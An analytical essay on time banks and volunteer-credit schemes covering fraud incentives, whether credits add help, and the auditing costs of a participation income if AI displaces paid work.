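In accounts of small time banks, members rarely claim hours they had not worked. The Tasmanian exchange expelled two traders over an unpaid debt, but Krabbe describes no false claims there.

Credits may buy too little to be worth faking. Time bank members often find credits easier to earn than to spend, so for many *v* is close to zero. Anyone who wants more help than they have earned can usually go into debit, which is easier than persuading a neighbour to confirm false hours. If this explanation is right, we would expect unpaid debts and few false hours, which is what happened in Tasmania.

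Members also know one another. A false entry needs a neighbour's agreement, and a cheat who is discovered would lose friends as well as credits, so the chance of being caught (*p*) and the penalty (*F*) are both higher than the rules alone would make them. Gómez found that abuse in Argentina was concentrated in the large clubs, while small closed groups survived. This seems to support the explanation, but the small groups' vouchers also bought less, so there was less to gain from abusing them, which would have produced the same pattern.

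Time banks may find no fraud because nobody audits their entries. If a coordinator checked 50 random entries and found nothing wrong, the false-entry rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A group of 25 members who each give an hour a month would need at least two months to produce 50 entries. Phoning members to check an entry would not expose two friends who had agreed on their story.

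Some evidence suggests there is little hidden fraud. Time bank members often fail to log help they gave, and people who don't bother to claim credits they earned are unlikely to make up claims. The low value of credits and members' familiarity with one another are enough to explain why fraud is uncommon, but nobody can measure its rate without audits.

### Does cheating rise with what a credit buys?

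The cases roughly fit the claim that it does.

| Scheme | What a credit gives | Reported cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Small time bank | An hour of a neighbour's help | Some unpaid debts, hardly any false hours |
| SETI@home | A place in a ranking | Some users sent in made-up results |
| Chinese volunteer records | Progress towards graduating | False hours openly on sale |
| Argentine barter clubs | Food | Mass forgery, and organisers issuing notes to themselves |

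SETI@home volunteers lent their computers' spare time to search radio signals for signs of alien life, and earned credits that bought nothing. Kash and colleagues note that some volunteers still returned fake results to climb the table of top contributors. The *v* in the model therefore has to include status as well as goods, and schemes that offer only status still need checks.

The other cases differ from time banks in how easy faking was, as well as in what a credit was worth. Chinese students could buy credits from insiders and Argentine shoppers could buy forged notes at a kiosk, whereas a time-bank member has to talk a neighbour into lying. Faking was therefore easiest where credits bought most. Reporters and officials also look harder where money is involved, so the table exaggerates the contrast.

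The Argentine networks allow a fairer comparison because their members went through the same crisis. The network with the weakest controls had the most forgery, which suggests that *c* and *p* matter as well as *v*. But its notes also circulated nationwide, which made them more useful to a forger. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that cheating becomes common once a credit is worth clearly more than it costs to fake.

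Nanjing could use its existing records to test whether cheating rises with what a credit buys. Some students there volunteer to meet a degree requirement and carry on afterwards. Once they have met it, an extra hour is worth less to them, while the app, the spot checks and the students themselves stay the same. If cheating does rise with a credit's value, officials will have cancelled a larger share of these students' orders from before they met the requirement than from after.

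## Who takes part, and whether credits bring more help

A ledger with no false entries can still overstate what a scheme achieves. If a driver would have taken her neighbour to the doctor anyway, her credit produced no extra help. Evaluators use "additionality" to mean the help that people would not have given without the credits. Membership surveys show who joins and ledgers show how much they exchange, but measuring additionality also requires knowing what the same people would have done without the scheme.

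### Who joins

The 233 members who answered Collom's survey of an American time bank were mostly women, mostly white and overwhelmingly liberal. Nearly half had first heard of the time bank from a relative or friend, and 61 per cent already knew a member when they joined. Only 7 per cent had learned of it from a newspaper or television. Schemes that spread through friends tend to miss people who have few friends. Feeling less lonely ranked 29th of 30 reasons for joining, and almost three-quarters of respondents never or hardly ever went to the social events.

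This time bank had no parent organisation. Many others belong to hospitals, schools, churches or social agencies, and Collom notes that these recruit mainly people who are old, poor or disabled. Membership seems to depend largely on who does the recruiting. Of the 23 American time banks that Xu and colleagues studied, four were Black-led and set up to strengthen low-income communities of colour, one served working-class immigrants, and another had many international graduate students. The rest tended to have white, older and middle-class members.

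Members' motives also vary. In Collom's survey, members rated expanding their purchasing power highest among reasons for joining, at an average of 3.44 out of four. When the British researcher Gill Seyfang surveyed a time bank in 2002, 78 per cent of members said they had joined to help others, 44 per cent to get help and only 17 per cent to earn credits. The two surveys asked the question differently, and people may prefer to tell a researcher that they are generous. Even so, if only one member in six joined to earn credits, that cannot have been the main reason for the rest.

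Surveys of people who have not yet joined a time bank are a poor guide to who will. In *The influencing factors of participation in time banking volunteer service*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at a Nanjing university school that trains people to work in elderly care. They received 374 responses and kept the 254 that were complete and consistent. Of those, 210 students, or 83 per cent, were willing to volunteer for older people. They had chosen elderly care as a career, so they were probably keener than most. If everyone whose answers were discarded was unwilling, the share falls to 56 per cent. Wu and colleagues also report a pronounced gap between students' willingness and their actual participation.

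### How much members exchange

Recorded help per person is low in almost every scheme. Two of the organisations in the table, Elderplan and Spice, issue service credits. Elderplan is a health plan for older people in Brooklyn. Its totals come from Boonstra and colleagues. Spice, now called Tempo, is a social enterprise that began in Wales. People earn its credits by volunteering for organisations such as housing associations and spend them on events, training and leisure. Its totals come from the New Economics Foundation's *Money with a purpose*, a report on European currency projects.

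| Scheme | People | Recorded help | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Maine, 2002–06 | 319 members and organisations | 6,712 hours | 21 hours |
| Elderplan | About 7,000 | About 150,000 hours | 21 hours |
| Spice, to about 2015 | About 18,000 | About 450,000 credits | 25 hours |
| Nanjing, 2019 to June 2026 | 94,000 | 920,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Nansha, Guangzhou, 2013–21 | 105,810 | 89,576 services | Less than one service |

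Even the 25 hours at Spice equal about three working days, spread over the whole time each person took part. *Examining the role of intrinsic and extrinsic cues from service requirement narratives* (2024) reports the Nansha figures. If each service there took only one member to carry out, at least 16,000 members never gave any help.

Averages also don't show how unevenly members share the work. Boonstra and colleagues describe time banks as having a small, active core and many inactive members. Zhao Xiuying, the Nanjing volunteer whose balance once passed 3,000 hours, had saved about as many hours as 300 average volunteers combined. For example, if a fifth of Portland's members had given four-fifths of the help, they would have averaged 84 hours each and everyone else about five.

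Inactive members may still want to take part. Three-quarters of Collom's respondents wanted to receive services more often, and 56 per cent wanted to provide more. Yet 59 per cent said that a lack of calls from other members limited their participation at least to some extent, and nearly half found other members hard to reach. People in the same time bank who wanted to give or receive help were not finding each other, a problem that a coordinator can fix but a more generous credit probably can't.

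#### Which requests people answer

The Nansha study began with 21,969 requests for help posted between 2014 and 2021. The researchers dropped those that were very short, duplicated or missing information, and analysed the remaining 12,399. Volunteers had completed 76 per cent of these. Across the whole platform, completed services came to 64 per cent of posts, so the analysed requests had a higher completion rate than posts overall.

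Requests were more likely to succeed if they offered more coins and less likely if they took more hours. Those that mentioned company, conversation or loneliness also did better, while those that described illness, poverty or disability did slightly worse. The researchers think sad stories put volunteers off. A simpler explanation is that someone who mentions paralysis or kidney failure often needs help that is harder to give than a chat.

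The result for coins does not show that a higher reward produced more help overall. A volunteer with a free afternoon may have passed over a request offering 12 coins to take one offering 24. In that case, the first request goes unmet and the total amount of help stays the same.

### How many schemes survive

Xu and colleagues compiled a list of more than 480 time banks in the United States in 2017, close to the 500 or so that Nahas counted in 2026. The total can stay steady even if many time banks close, as long as new ones replace them. Of the 23 time banks that Xu and colleagues studied, seven were inactive. Two of these never got beyond planning, three closed within a year of launching, and two closed after several active years.

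Twenty-one of the 23 groups launched, and at least one in seven of those did not last a year. The true share is probably higher, because a group that closed after a few months is hard to trace and its founder may not want to talk about it. The two main reasons for failing to launch were the founder's lack of help and lack of time. Only about a quarter of the 23 had a paid lead coordinator.

Xu and colleagues object to treating closure as failure. The founder of the Toledo Time Bank, which lasted a few months, said its main effect was to show how generous people were. That is a reasonable way to judge a neighbourhood project where people trade favours within weeks, but it would not console someone who had saved hours there for old age.

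Cahn and Gray (2020) put British membership at about 32,000, with more than 3,000 organisations registered on time-banking software. Timebanking UK's totals for October 2026 were 26,065 members and 4,457 organisations. If the two sets of figures cover the same groups, which they may not, membership fell by almost a fifth while the number of organisations rose by almost half.

### Why joiners differ from everyone else

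Suppose time-bank members give an average of five hours of help a month, while neighbours who have not joined give two. It is tempting to credit the time bank with the three-hour difference. But people who already help a lot are more likely to join. If these members would have given four hours without the time bank, then

5 − 2 = (5 − 4) + (4 − 2).

The first bracket is the effect of joining, which is one hour. The second is the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway, which is two hours. A survey of members and non-members measures only the sum of the two.

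Asking members how much they helped before they joined does not show how much joining increased their help. People often join after they retire or their children leave home, when they would have had more time to help anyway. Someone who went from one hour a month to five might have reached four without joining.

Besides issuing credits, a time bank employs or recruits a coordinator who phones people and asks for help. Some people haven't volunteered simply because nobody has asked them, so these calls could bring in help even without credits. To isolate the effect of the credits, a researcher needs a second scheme with the same coordinator and tasks but no credits.

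The most direct estimate of how much extra help a time bank brings comes from its members. In Seyfang's 2002 research, British participants said that 42 per cent of their exchanges would not have happened without the time bank, according to Boonstra and colleagues. By that estimate, a scheme that gave a £5 reward for every hour would spend about £12 for each hour it added. But members can only guess what they would otherwise have done, and their answers cover everything the time bank does, including introductions, not just its credits.

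### Programmes judged by their own members

Elderplan was one of the best known of the early American schemes. Rowe, in *The Basic Function of Money*, explains that it was one of a group of experiments Congress authorised to prevent illness among older people. For example, a widower might avoid returning to hospital if someone made sure he ate properly after he left. Members needed far more of this help than Elderplan could buy with its allotment from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, so it used service credits to get members to help one another.

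Older people gave one another 150,000 hours of help under Elderplan's scheme, but that total does not show how many would have volunteered if Elderplan had asked without offering credits. In 2002 the journalist Susan Dentzer compared the possible role of time credits in long-term care to that of windmills and solar panels in energy, "a small, unconventional, even noble way of serving the few". Time credits are still about as marginal as they were then, although wind and solar power have since become major sources of electricity.

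#### Spice in Britain

Spice commissioned a larger evaluation from the consultancy Apteligen, which ran from 2012 to 2014. The consultants collected 1,102 survey responses from credit users in three waves, surveyed 291 representatives of partner organisations, interviewed 20 of them and held 22 workshops. The main results, in the New Economics Foundation's summary, were favourable:

- More than half of users were volunteering in their communities for the first time.
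- Four in five expected to go on giving their time.
- Two-thirds said the credits had improved their quality of life, and 71 per cent had made new friends.
- Among the partner organisations, 74 per cent reported making better use of local skills and resources.

The first result is the most relevant to whether credits bring more help, because someone who has never volunteered before is less likely to have started without encouragement. But Boonstra and colleagues put the share of new volunteers in Spice's programmes at 25 per cent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a new volunteer, and neither shows how many newcomers would have responded to an ordinary appeal.

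The New Economics Foundation also says Spice users volunteer far more often than the British average, but it compares the 62 per cent of Spice users who give time at least once a week with the 66 per cent of volunteers nationally who do so at least once a month. The size of the gap is unknown without the national weekly figure or the monthly figure for Spice.

Figures for the early Welsh programmes need even more caution. Boonstra and colleagues report that the number of active citizens rose from 278 to 2,981 between 2005 and 2008, but they take this from a work published in 2007, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. They also report that crime fell by 17 per cent in Bettws, where more than 500 young people took part, but crime may have fallen in neighbouring places too.

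In Amsterdam, a district council's scheme pays one note, called a Makkie, for an hour of community work. Half the users surveyed said it had helped them make new friends, but only 31 people answered. In its first year, residents earned 2,040 Makkies and spent 288. That could mean the rewards had little to do with people's decision to help, that residents were saving up, or that they disliked what was on offer.

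#### Health

Many organisers hope members will become healthier and less isolated. Among Spice users, 45 per cent said they felt healthier, 49 per cent said they felt less isolated, and 19 per cent said they had less need for a doctor or social care.

VNSNY's *Impact of the TimeBank on its Membership* (2009) reported that every member of a New York time bank had benefited from joining, but the survey covered only active members aged 60 and over. Anyone who got nothing out of it had probably stopped taking part, so a result near 100 per cent was likely.

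Doctors and social workers tend to refer people to these schemes when they are at their lowest, perhaps after a bereavement or an operation. Many would feel better six months later whatever they did. If 30 of 100 such people would feel healthier without joining, and 45 of 100 members say they feel healthier, the scheme has helped only 15 of them. None of these surveys measured how many people would have improved without the scheme.

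Some evaluations also came from people close to the scheme. The Rushey Green surgery in London ran a time bank for its patients, and one of its own doctors evaluated it, according to *Keeping the GPAway* (2016). In *The Application of Time Banking in Elderly Caring*, Ding and Li (2022) noted at the outset that researchers had not agreed on the effect on older people. They searched eight databases and found 22 studies that met their criteria.

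#### When the comparison group chose itself

A comparison group does not remove the problem if its members differ from participants from the start. In the Belgian province of Limburg, residents of some municipalities earn points for environmentally friendly behaviour, such as taking goods to a second-hand shop, and spend the points on things like swimming and train tickets. Municipalities with the scheme had a quarter of the province's population but were home to 160 of the 260 people who joined an environmental awareness campaign. Their residents were almost five times as likely to take part as people elsewhere in the province.

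The points may explain some of this. But only ten of 44 municipalities had adopted the green reward scheme by the end of 2013, and those ten probably already had greener voters than the rest.

### Credits and no credits in Hong Kong

Lu, Chui and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting Late-Life Volunteering With Timebanking*, came closer to testing whether credits bring additional help. They recruited people aged 50 and over through community centres and ran the same volunteering programme in six districts. Volunteers helped at workshops, visited people at home or phoned them, and all of them signed up and logged their hours in the same app.

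Volunteers in three districts also earned a credit for each hour, worth HK$20 (about US$2.60) in day trips, home-made cookies or restaurant coupons. Volunteers in the other three, which had similar social and economic conditions, earned nothing. Because the organisation and tasks were the same, the difference between the groups should be due to the credits. The trial lasted a year from early 2021, and the pandemic delayed the rewards until halfway through.

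| Before the trial | Credits (116 people) | No credits (114 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 63.5 | 66.2 |
| Years of volunteering | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| Volunteered in the past six months | 65.5% | 49.1% |
| Hours a week | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| Intention to volunteer (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.88 |

By the end of the study, credits had added an estimated 1.37 hours of volunteering a week, after adjusting for age, experience and other differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 2.54 hours, so the effect could be tiny or large. At six months, when volunteers knew about the rewards but had not yet received any, the gap was 0.91 hours and could have been due to chance.

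Credits did not raise the share of people who volunteered. Lu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to get people started during a pandemic. This seems more likely than their other explanation, that the share was already high in the credit group and had little room to grow. A third of that group had not volunteered in the previous six months, so the share could still have risen.

The credit group finished only 0.09 points ahead of the other group in intention to volunteer, measured on a five-point scale. Credits raised its intention by 0.51 points relative to the other group, but it had started 0.42 points lower after adjustment.

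#### How much of the help was extra

The results allow a rough estimate of additionality. The credit group began at 1.78 hours a week. The other group's hours rose by about 0.11 over the year, so without credits the first group might have reached 1.89. Adding 1.37 gives 3.26 hours, of which

1.37 ÷ 3.26 ≈ 42 per cent

was additional. This matches the estimate by Seyfang's British members exactly, which must be partly coincidence, because the confidence interval allows anything from about 10 to 57 per cent. If every hour earned a credit and everyone spent their credits, each extra hour would cost about HK$48, with a range from HK$35 to HK$209.

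The figure could be too high or too low for three reasons. With only three districts on each side, one energetic community centre could account for much of the difference. About 35 per cent of the people recruited for the credit group were missing at the end, compared with 25 per cent in the other group, and those who stayed may have been keener. Volunteers also relied on memory to report the hours they gave outside the programme.

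The programme drew some people away from other voluntary work. Lu and colleagues counted volunteer hours both inside and outside the programme, so someone who switched organisations did not appear to be helping more. They did not count informal favours, so a volunteer who earned credits for phoning strangers and had less time to help her sister would still appear to be helping more.

They also found that the 25 people who had used a reward themselves gave 2.09 more hours a week than others in the credit group, and took this as a sign that enjoying a reward leads people to volunteer more. But people who volunteer more also have more credits to spend, so volunteering more could equally have led them to use a reward.

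### Tokens among strangers

Laboratory experiments can assign people to a system with or without tokens, so who chooses to join doesn't skew the comparison. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust Among Strangers*, had participants meet a series of anonymous partners, whom they could help at a cost to themselves. Helping was worthwhile only if another stranger would return the favour later. Groups ranged from two people to 32, according to a press account on the blog Financial Cryptography. Group size did not change the gains from cooperating or what participants could observe about others.

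An example shows why cooperation was possible without tokens. Suppose a helper gives up one point and the person helped gains three, each person is the helper in half the rounds, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. If everybody always helps, each person gains an average of (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 point a round and can expect nine more rounds. Refusing to help saves one point now, but if everyone then stops helping, the person who refused loses an expected nine points later and so would have done better to keep helping.

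This calculation does not depend on group size, but cooperation declined as groups grew, probably because the arrangement survives only while everyone trusts everyone else. If one person in 20 sometimes refuses to help, 90 per cent of pairs will include no such person, compared with only 19 per cent of groups of 32. In a large group, a refusal is almost certain, and nobody can tell whether it is an isolated lapse or the start of a wider breakdown.

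The researchers then introduced tokens with no value of their own, which participants could earn by helping someone and later give to someone else in return for help. With tokens, cooperation stayed at about the same level as groups grew. A helper now only had to believe that the next stranger would accept a token, rather than trust the whole group to be generous. Camera and Casari (2012) similarly found in *The coordination value of monetary exchange* that strangers did not settle into a habit of helping one another without tokens, and that tokens increased cooperation.

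According to the press account, the tokens, though only an artificial currency, also reduced participants' natural generosity. In small groups, where people might have helped freely, some presumably began to wait for a token first. In actual time banks, by contrast, Boonstra and colleagues found that members often stop using the currency once they become friends.

These experiments are the best evidence that credits can produce help that would not otherwise happen, and they suggest that the effect is largest among strangers. Credits are therefore easier to justify on a city platform with 94,000 volunteers than in a club of 25 neighbours. But the experiments left out most of the difficulties of a real scheme. Every act of help was the same, and the researchers could see each one, so participants could not claim a token for help they had not given.

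### Whether rewards drive out goodwill

People who help out of kindness may do less once there is a reward, because the work starts to feel like a badly paid job. In the terms used earlier, a credit adds *p*, the price of what members get back, but may lower *h*, the value they put on the helping itself. Suppose a volunteer gets $8 worth of satisfaction from an hour's visit. If a credit worth $2.60 reduces this satisfaction to $5, the visit is worth only $7.60 to her, and she is less likely to go than when she received nothing. A credit worth more than $3 would outweigh the loss, so small rewards are more likely to reduce helping.

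Hours rose in the Hong Kong trial, so any such loss there was smaller than the gain. The researchers held focus groups with 17 people from the credit group. All regarded the rewards as recognition, including those who never claimed one. Some left their credits unspent to protect their own reasons for volunteering. Others wanted a reward but feared that asking a social worker how to claim it would look greedy, and some could not use the app.

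Credits may have an advantage over cash in hand. Volunteers who feel insulted by payment can ignore their balance and carry on as before, and the scheme doesn't have to provide the reward. The advantage disappears if people need to spend credits to live, because they then have to claim them.

*Rewarding Volunteers* describes a field experiment with the American Red Cross in which researchers offered some people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to give blood. The offers made people more likely to donate, and larger cards worked better, which is evidence against the idea that rewards usually discourage donors. The cards had no long-term effect, so they neither created nor damaged a habit of donating.

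Some donors who come for a gift card would have given elsewhere or at another time anyway. If 100 people donate at a blood drive with gift cards instead of the usual 60, and 15 of the extra 40 skipped another drive to come, the net gain is 25 donations. A local time bank that counts only its own hours can likewise overstate how much help it adds, because members might otherwise have given some of that help elsewhere.

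Symbolic awards also increased effort in the experiments on Wikipedia and in Zambian hair salons. Rewards can discourage people, as the tokens seem to have done in small groups, but in these field studies people usually helped more while the reward lasted.

### Which findings have a comparison group

| Finding | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Credits added about 1.4 hours a week in Hong Kong | Similar volunteers without credits | The two groups differed from the start |
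| Tokens kept large groups of strangers cooperating | The same game without tokens | Real help is harder to check |
| Gift cards increased blood donation | People without the offer | Some donors came from other blood drives |
| Points encouraged green behaviour in Limburg | Municipalities without points | Councils chose whether to adopt them |
| 42 per cent of British exchanges were additional | Members' estimates | Members had to guess what they would have done |
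| Half of Spice's users were new volunteers | Users' answers | An ordinary appeal might have recruited them |
| Members feel healthier and less isolated | Members' answers | Some would have recovered anyway |

The two kinds of evidence disagree about new volunteers. Spice's users say that credits came with a large influx of people who had never volunteered, while the only trial with a comparison group, in Hong Kong, found longer hours but no rise in the share of people taking part. That trial was small and recruited through community centres, where many people were already volunteers. It therefore provides little evidence about people who don't use such centres, whom a scheme would have to reach to reward contribution across a whole population.

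## Income and standing if AI does most paid work

Some heads of AI companies think many people may no longer be able to live on wages, and Knight (2026) quotes three of them in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that if AI permanently cuts the demand for labour on a large scale, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which taxes on AI companies or capital gains could finance. Elon Musk expects work to become optional within 20 years, perhaps within 10, and predicts a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. He wants citizens to own a stake in the wealth that AI produces, or to receive an allotment of computing power.

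Rogelberg (2026) reported that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, had called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, favors the idea but distrusts some of its new supporters, because a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance for AI while a few companies keep the gains.

Evidence that AI is eliminating jobs is mixed. In an April 2026 debate in Semafor, a sceptic cited early research by Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, although employers were hiring fewer young people. Unemployment in the United States was 4.3 per cent. The sceptic expected people to move into other work, including new industries, as AI took over their old tasks. These figures reflect the effects of earlier AI models, and models have improved quickly since. The American journalist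 Robert Kuttner was also a sceptic at first. In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (2026), he describes spending half an hour on the phone with a human agent who could not sort out his phone plan, then five minutes with an AI that could. He now expects call centres to disappear within a few years.

Kuttner retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief, in which automation leaves only one worker, whose job is to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth and what everyone else would do for a living. Basic income and public ownership address only the first question, while schemes that reward contribution are meant to address both.

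### Who would get money, and for what

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work condition. A participation income would go only to people who work, study, volunteer or care for someone. A job guarantee offers a public job to anyone who wants one. In *Designing monetary infrastructures for the common good*, Massó proposes Twin Money, a second currency that the state would issue to people for care and community work.

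| Proposal | What people must do for the money | What officials must check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Nothing | Identity and residence |
| Public ownership of AI wealth | Nothing | Identity and citizenship |
| Participation income | Work, study, care or volunteer | That each person did so |
| Job guarantee | Take a public job | Attendance |
| Stipended volunteering | Complete set tasks | Each task |
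| Twin Money | Care or community work | Each contribution, and what it is worth |

In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal (Janus Debates Preview Part 3)*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues against any condition on help. He objects that present policy makes people in need prove they deserve it, mainly by showing that they will work for people better off than themselves. A basic income large enough to live on would make taking part voluntary. It would still need some checks, and residence rules might exclude more people than the work-history rules of existing benefits do, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026).

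In the OpenResearch trial that Mureithi describes, about 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, whereas critics of basic income often fear that people would stop working. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some gains in wellbeing faded after the first year. Because the payments were temporary and jobs were available, the trial cannot show how people would live if there were few jobs.

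The fading gains are consistent with *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a research review which concludes that a job gives people status, purpose and daily structure, and that retirement speeds up cognitive decline. Cash replaces only the wage, but volunteering can provide many of the other benefits. This does not mean governments should pay for volunteering, because people with a basic income could volunteer anyway.

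*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 6,224 people about how they would spend their time with a guaranteed basic income. Those who value work for its own sake, or for what it does for the community, were much more likely to choose volunteering or family care. This implies that requiring such contributions in return for the income would mostly change the behaviour of people who work for the money. However, the answers are only intentions, and the students surveyed in Nanjing volunteered much less than they said they would.

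Pérez-Muñoz's *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities* argues that voluntary effort would leave important needs unmet, and that people would do more to meet them with a participation income than with a basic income. This depends on which activities qualify for the payment. If coaching football and bathing a frail stranger both qualify, most people will choose football. The government would have to restrict the list or pay more for unpopular work, and the payment would then look more like a wage.

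An essay in Democracy Journal also argues for contribution, but through jobs. It opposes sharing AI revenue equally regardless of need, and proposes spending the money on creating jobs and on "broader forms of economic contribution".

### Atkinson's proposal and the trouble with enforcing it

Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, proposed the payment for political reasons. He wanted to reduce dependence on means-tested benefits and doubted that voters would support a payment with no conditions. His broad definition of participation covered employees, the self-employed, people who were ill, disabled or looking for work, students on approved courses, carers, and people doing approved kinds of voluntary work. The payment would have supplemented social insurance, not replaced it.

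Supporters also appeal to fairness. Hiilamo argues in *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* that people protected by a welfare state owe it something in return, and that visible free-riding would erode support for public services. Massó records an objection to such arguments: the duty to contribute binds only people who need the money, since someone living on investments can ignore it. Large-scale automation would make this objection stronger. A former call-centre worker would have to volunteer to cover her rent, while a shareholder in the company that replaced her would not. If she did not volunteer, she would also be free-riding on machines, with fewer people working to support her.

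De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, asked how officials would run such a scheme and tried three ways of writing its participation condition.

| Condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 hours a week of work, university study, charity work, or care for a dependent parent, child or spouse | Clear and easy to apply | Leaves out care for a neighbour, and invites sham charities and courses |
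| Substantial engagement in a socially valued activity | Matches the purpose | Each official decides what qualifies |
| A detailed list of approved activities | Precise | Too long for claimants to know, and it misses whatever its drafters did not foresee |

Their worry about sham charities was reasonable, since Chinese organisations have logged craft sessions as volunteering when the prize was only progress towards graduating.

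Checking is harder still, because care at home leaves no record comparable to those that show who has a job or a university place. Officials would have to inspect homes or take people's word. Time banks in Zhengzhou avoid this problem by excluding care that relatives are obliged to give. A participation income that did the same would lose many supporters, who want the state to recognise this work.

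De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government would have three choices, none of which would satisfy all of the scheme's supporters:

- It could check loosely, which would turn the payment into a basic income with a form to fill in.
- It could count only what is easy to verify, such as jobs and courses. This would resemble workfare, in which people must work or train for their benefits, and it would leave out many carers and volunteers.
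- It could enforce the broad condition strictly, with inspections and heavy penalties, which would cost the state money and claimants their privacy.

Supporters of basic income could accept loose checks on contribution, but people who care about reciprocity could not. The alliance behind participation income would probably break up once somebody had to write the rules. The political philosopher Brian Barry guessed that the cost and intrusion of checking would lead governments either to abandon the scheme or to make the payment unconditional. De Wispelaere and Stirton think governments could just as easily tighten the rules into workfare. They also warn that people are often penalised for the wrong thing under strict rules. Under the main American cash welfare programme, most penalties were for missing an appointment or filling in a form badly.

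#### Hiilamo's replies

Hiilamo, a professor of social policy in Helsinki, accepts much of this criticism and changes the proposal to pay only people on low incomes who now rely on social assistance, which avoids checking the whole population. This would greatly reduce the amount of checking today. If AI removed most wages, however, this group could include most adults, and that advantage would disappear.

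He would also let claimants help draw up the list of activities, since they often know best what they can do. A mother without qualifications might propose a part-time course. This makes the list less likely to miss something useful, but someone still has to approve each proposal, and an auditor would need to know what each claimant had agreed to do.

Hiilamo's most useful change is to guarantee everyone a minimum income first and pay the participation income as a top-up. People who failed the condition would then lose only the top-up. Hiilamo says this loss could not count as a sanction, but that holds only if the minimum covers food and rent. Someone whose guaranteed income falls $100 short of the rent still depends on the top-up for housing.

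### Money issued for care

Twin Money would pay carers and volunteers in a digital currency worth the same as the euro. Suppose the state certifies ten hours of a woman's care for her neighbour and values each hour at €12. She receives 120 units, which only she can spend. When she buys groceries with them, the units cease to exist and the state owes the shop €120, which it pays in ordinary euros. The shop pays tax on the sale as usual.

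Massó says that certified work, not taxation, would fund the income. But the state still has to tax, borrow or create money to pay the shop €120. This has the same effect on the public budget as giving the carer a €120 shopping voucher. If 50 million people each earned 120 units a week, it would cost €312 billion a year.

The design prevents some kinds of abuse, such as selling forged notes at a kiosk, as people did in Argentina, or buying up the currency to speculate. Holders could still spend it on a neighbour's groceries in return for cash, and its rules would not stop false certificates. Chinese students were able to buy volunteer hours without any transfer, because the sellers created new entries in the students' names.

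Massó leaves it to future research to decide which work would qualify and how it would be certified. Groceries would be priced at market rates, but the value of an hour of care would depend on its contribution to society, and Massó gives no formula for calculating that. Officials would therefore have to rank different kinds of help, and people's incomes would depend on the ranking. Massó wants participation to be voluntary and compatible with unconditional welfare, which would make the ranking matter less, but does not say how large either payment would be.

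*Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (Yamada, 2026), a simulation by an engineer at Toyota, suggests another risk. It models a basic income paid in a second currency that loses value over time, while jobs pay in ordinary money. In the model, people's willingness to do essential work depended mainly on the share of necessities they could buy with the second currency. If that share stayed below a certain level, essential work continued whatever the size of the payment, but above that level the supply of workers fell sharply. Even below it, people spent more time out of work as the share rose.

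Twin Money differs in that people would have to earn it and it would not lose value. But Massó wants shops to accept it widely, so it could cover most necessities. People might then prefer earning it through certified companionship to doing a hard job that still needed human workers. Yamada's simulated workers respond only to money and effort, so the model probably exaggerates how readily real people would leave their jobs.

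### How many auditors would it take?

The cost of checking depends on a few quantities that anyone can vary. Suppose 50 million people each contribute 10 hours a week, as in De Wispelaere and Stirton's first rule:

1. They give 50 million × 10 × 52 = 26 billion hours a year.
2. Recorded in two-hour blocks, that makes 13 billion entries.
3. Auditing 1 per cent means 130 million audits.
4. At 15 minutes each, the audits take 32.5 million hours.
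5. An auditor who works 1,625 hours a year can do 6,500 audits, so the scheme needs 20,000 full-time auditors.

| What changes | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 |
| One entry a week per person, not five | 4,000 |
| Half-hour entries | 80,000 |
| Home visits of 90 minutes, including travel | 120,000 |
| Audits of 10 per cent of entries | 200,000 |
| A five-minute call about every entry | About 670,000 |

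If each auditor cost $100,000 a year, 20,000 would cost $2 billion. Paying 50 million people $1,000 a month would cost $600 billion a year, so the audits would add a third of 1 per cent. Calling about every entry would add 11 per cent. On these assumptions, auditors' wages are not a strong objection to a participation income. Organising the help would cost more, because one coordinator for every 100 participants would mean 500,000 coordinators.

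A bigger problem is that auditors can check a false entry without exposing it. Each participant makes 260 entries a year, so a 1 per cent audit would check an average of 2.6 of them. If somebody invented all 260, auditors would have a 93 per cent chance of checking at least one. If audits expose half of the false entries they check, the chance of catching this person within a year is 73 per cent. If a friend confirms every invented visit and audits expose only one in 20, the chance is 12 per cent.

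The less likely a false claim is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid each hour of contribution gains $5,200 a year by inventing all 520 hours. If the chance of being caught is 73 per cent, a penalty of about $7,100 would make honesty the better choice. At 12 per cent, the penalty would have to be about $43,000, or three and a half years of payments, which a government could hardly collect from someone with no other income.

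Auditors also reject some honest entries. If they rejected 2 per cent of the honest entries they checked, and nearly all entries were honest, they would make about 2.6 million such mistakes a year. Carers would probably suffer more than employees, who can show a payslip. Stricter auditing would catch more cheats but also wrongly accuse more carers.

### What AI changes

AI could help at most stages. Software could match requests with offers, keep the log without anyone typing, fill in the forms that now cause people to lose benefits, and phone people to check entries. If a five-minute AI call cost 10 cents, checking all 13 billion entries this way would cost $1.3 billion a year, less than the cost of the 20,000 human auditors who check only one entry in a hundred.

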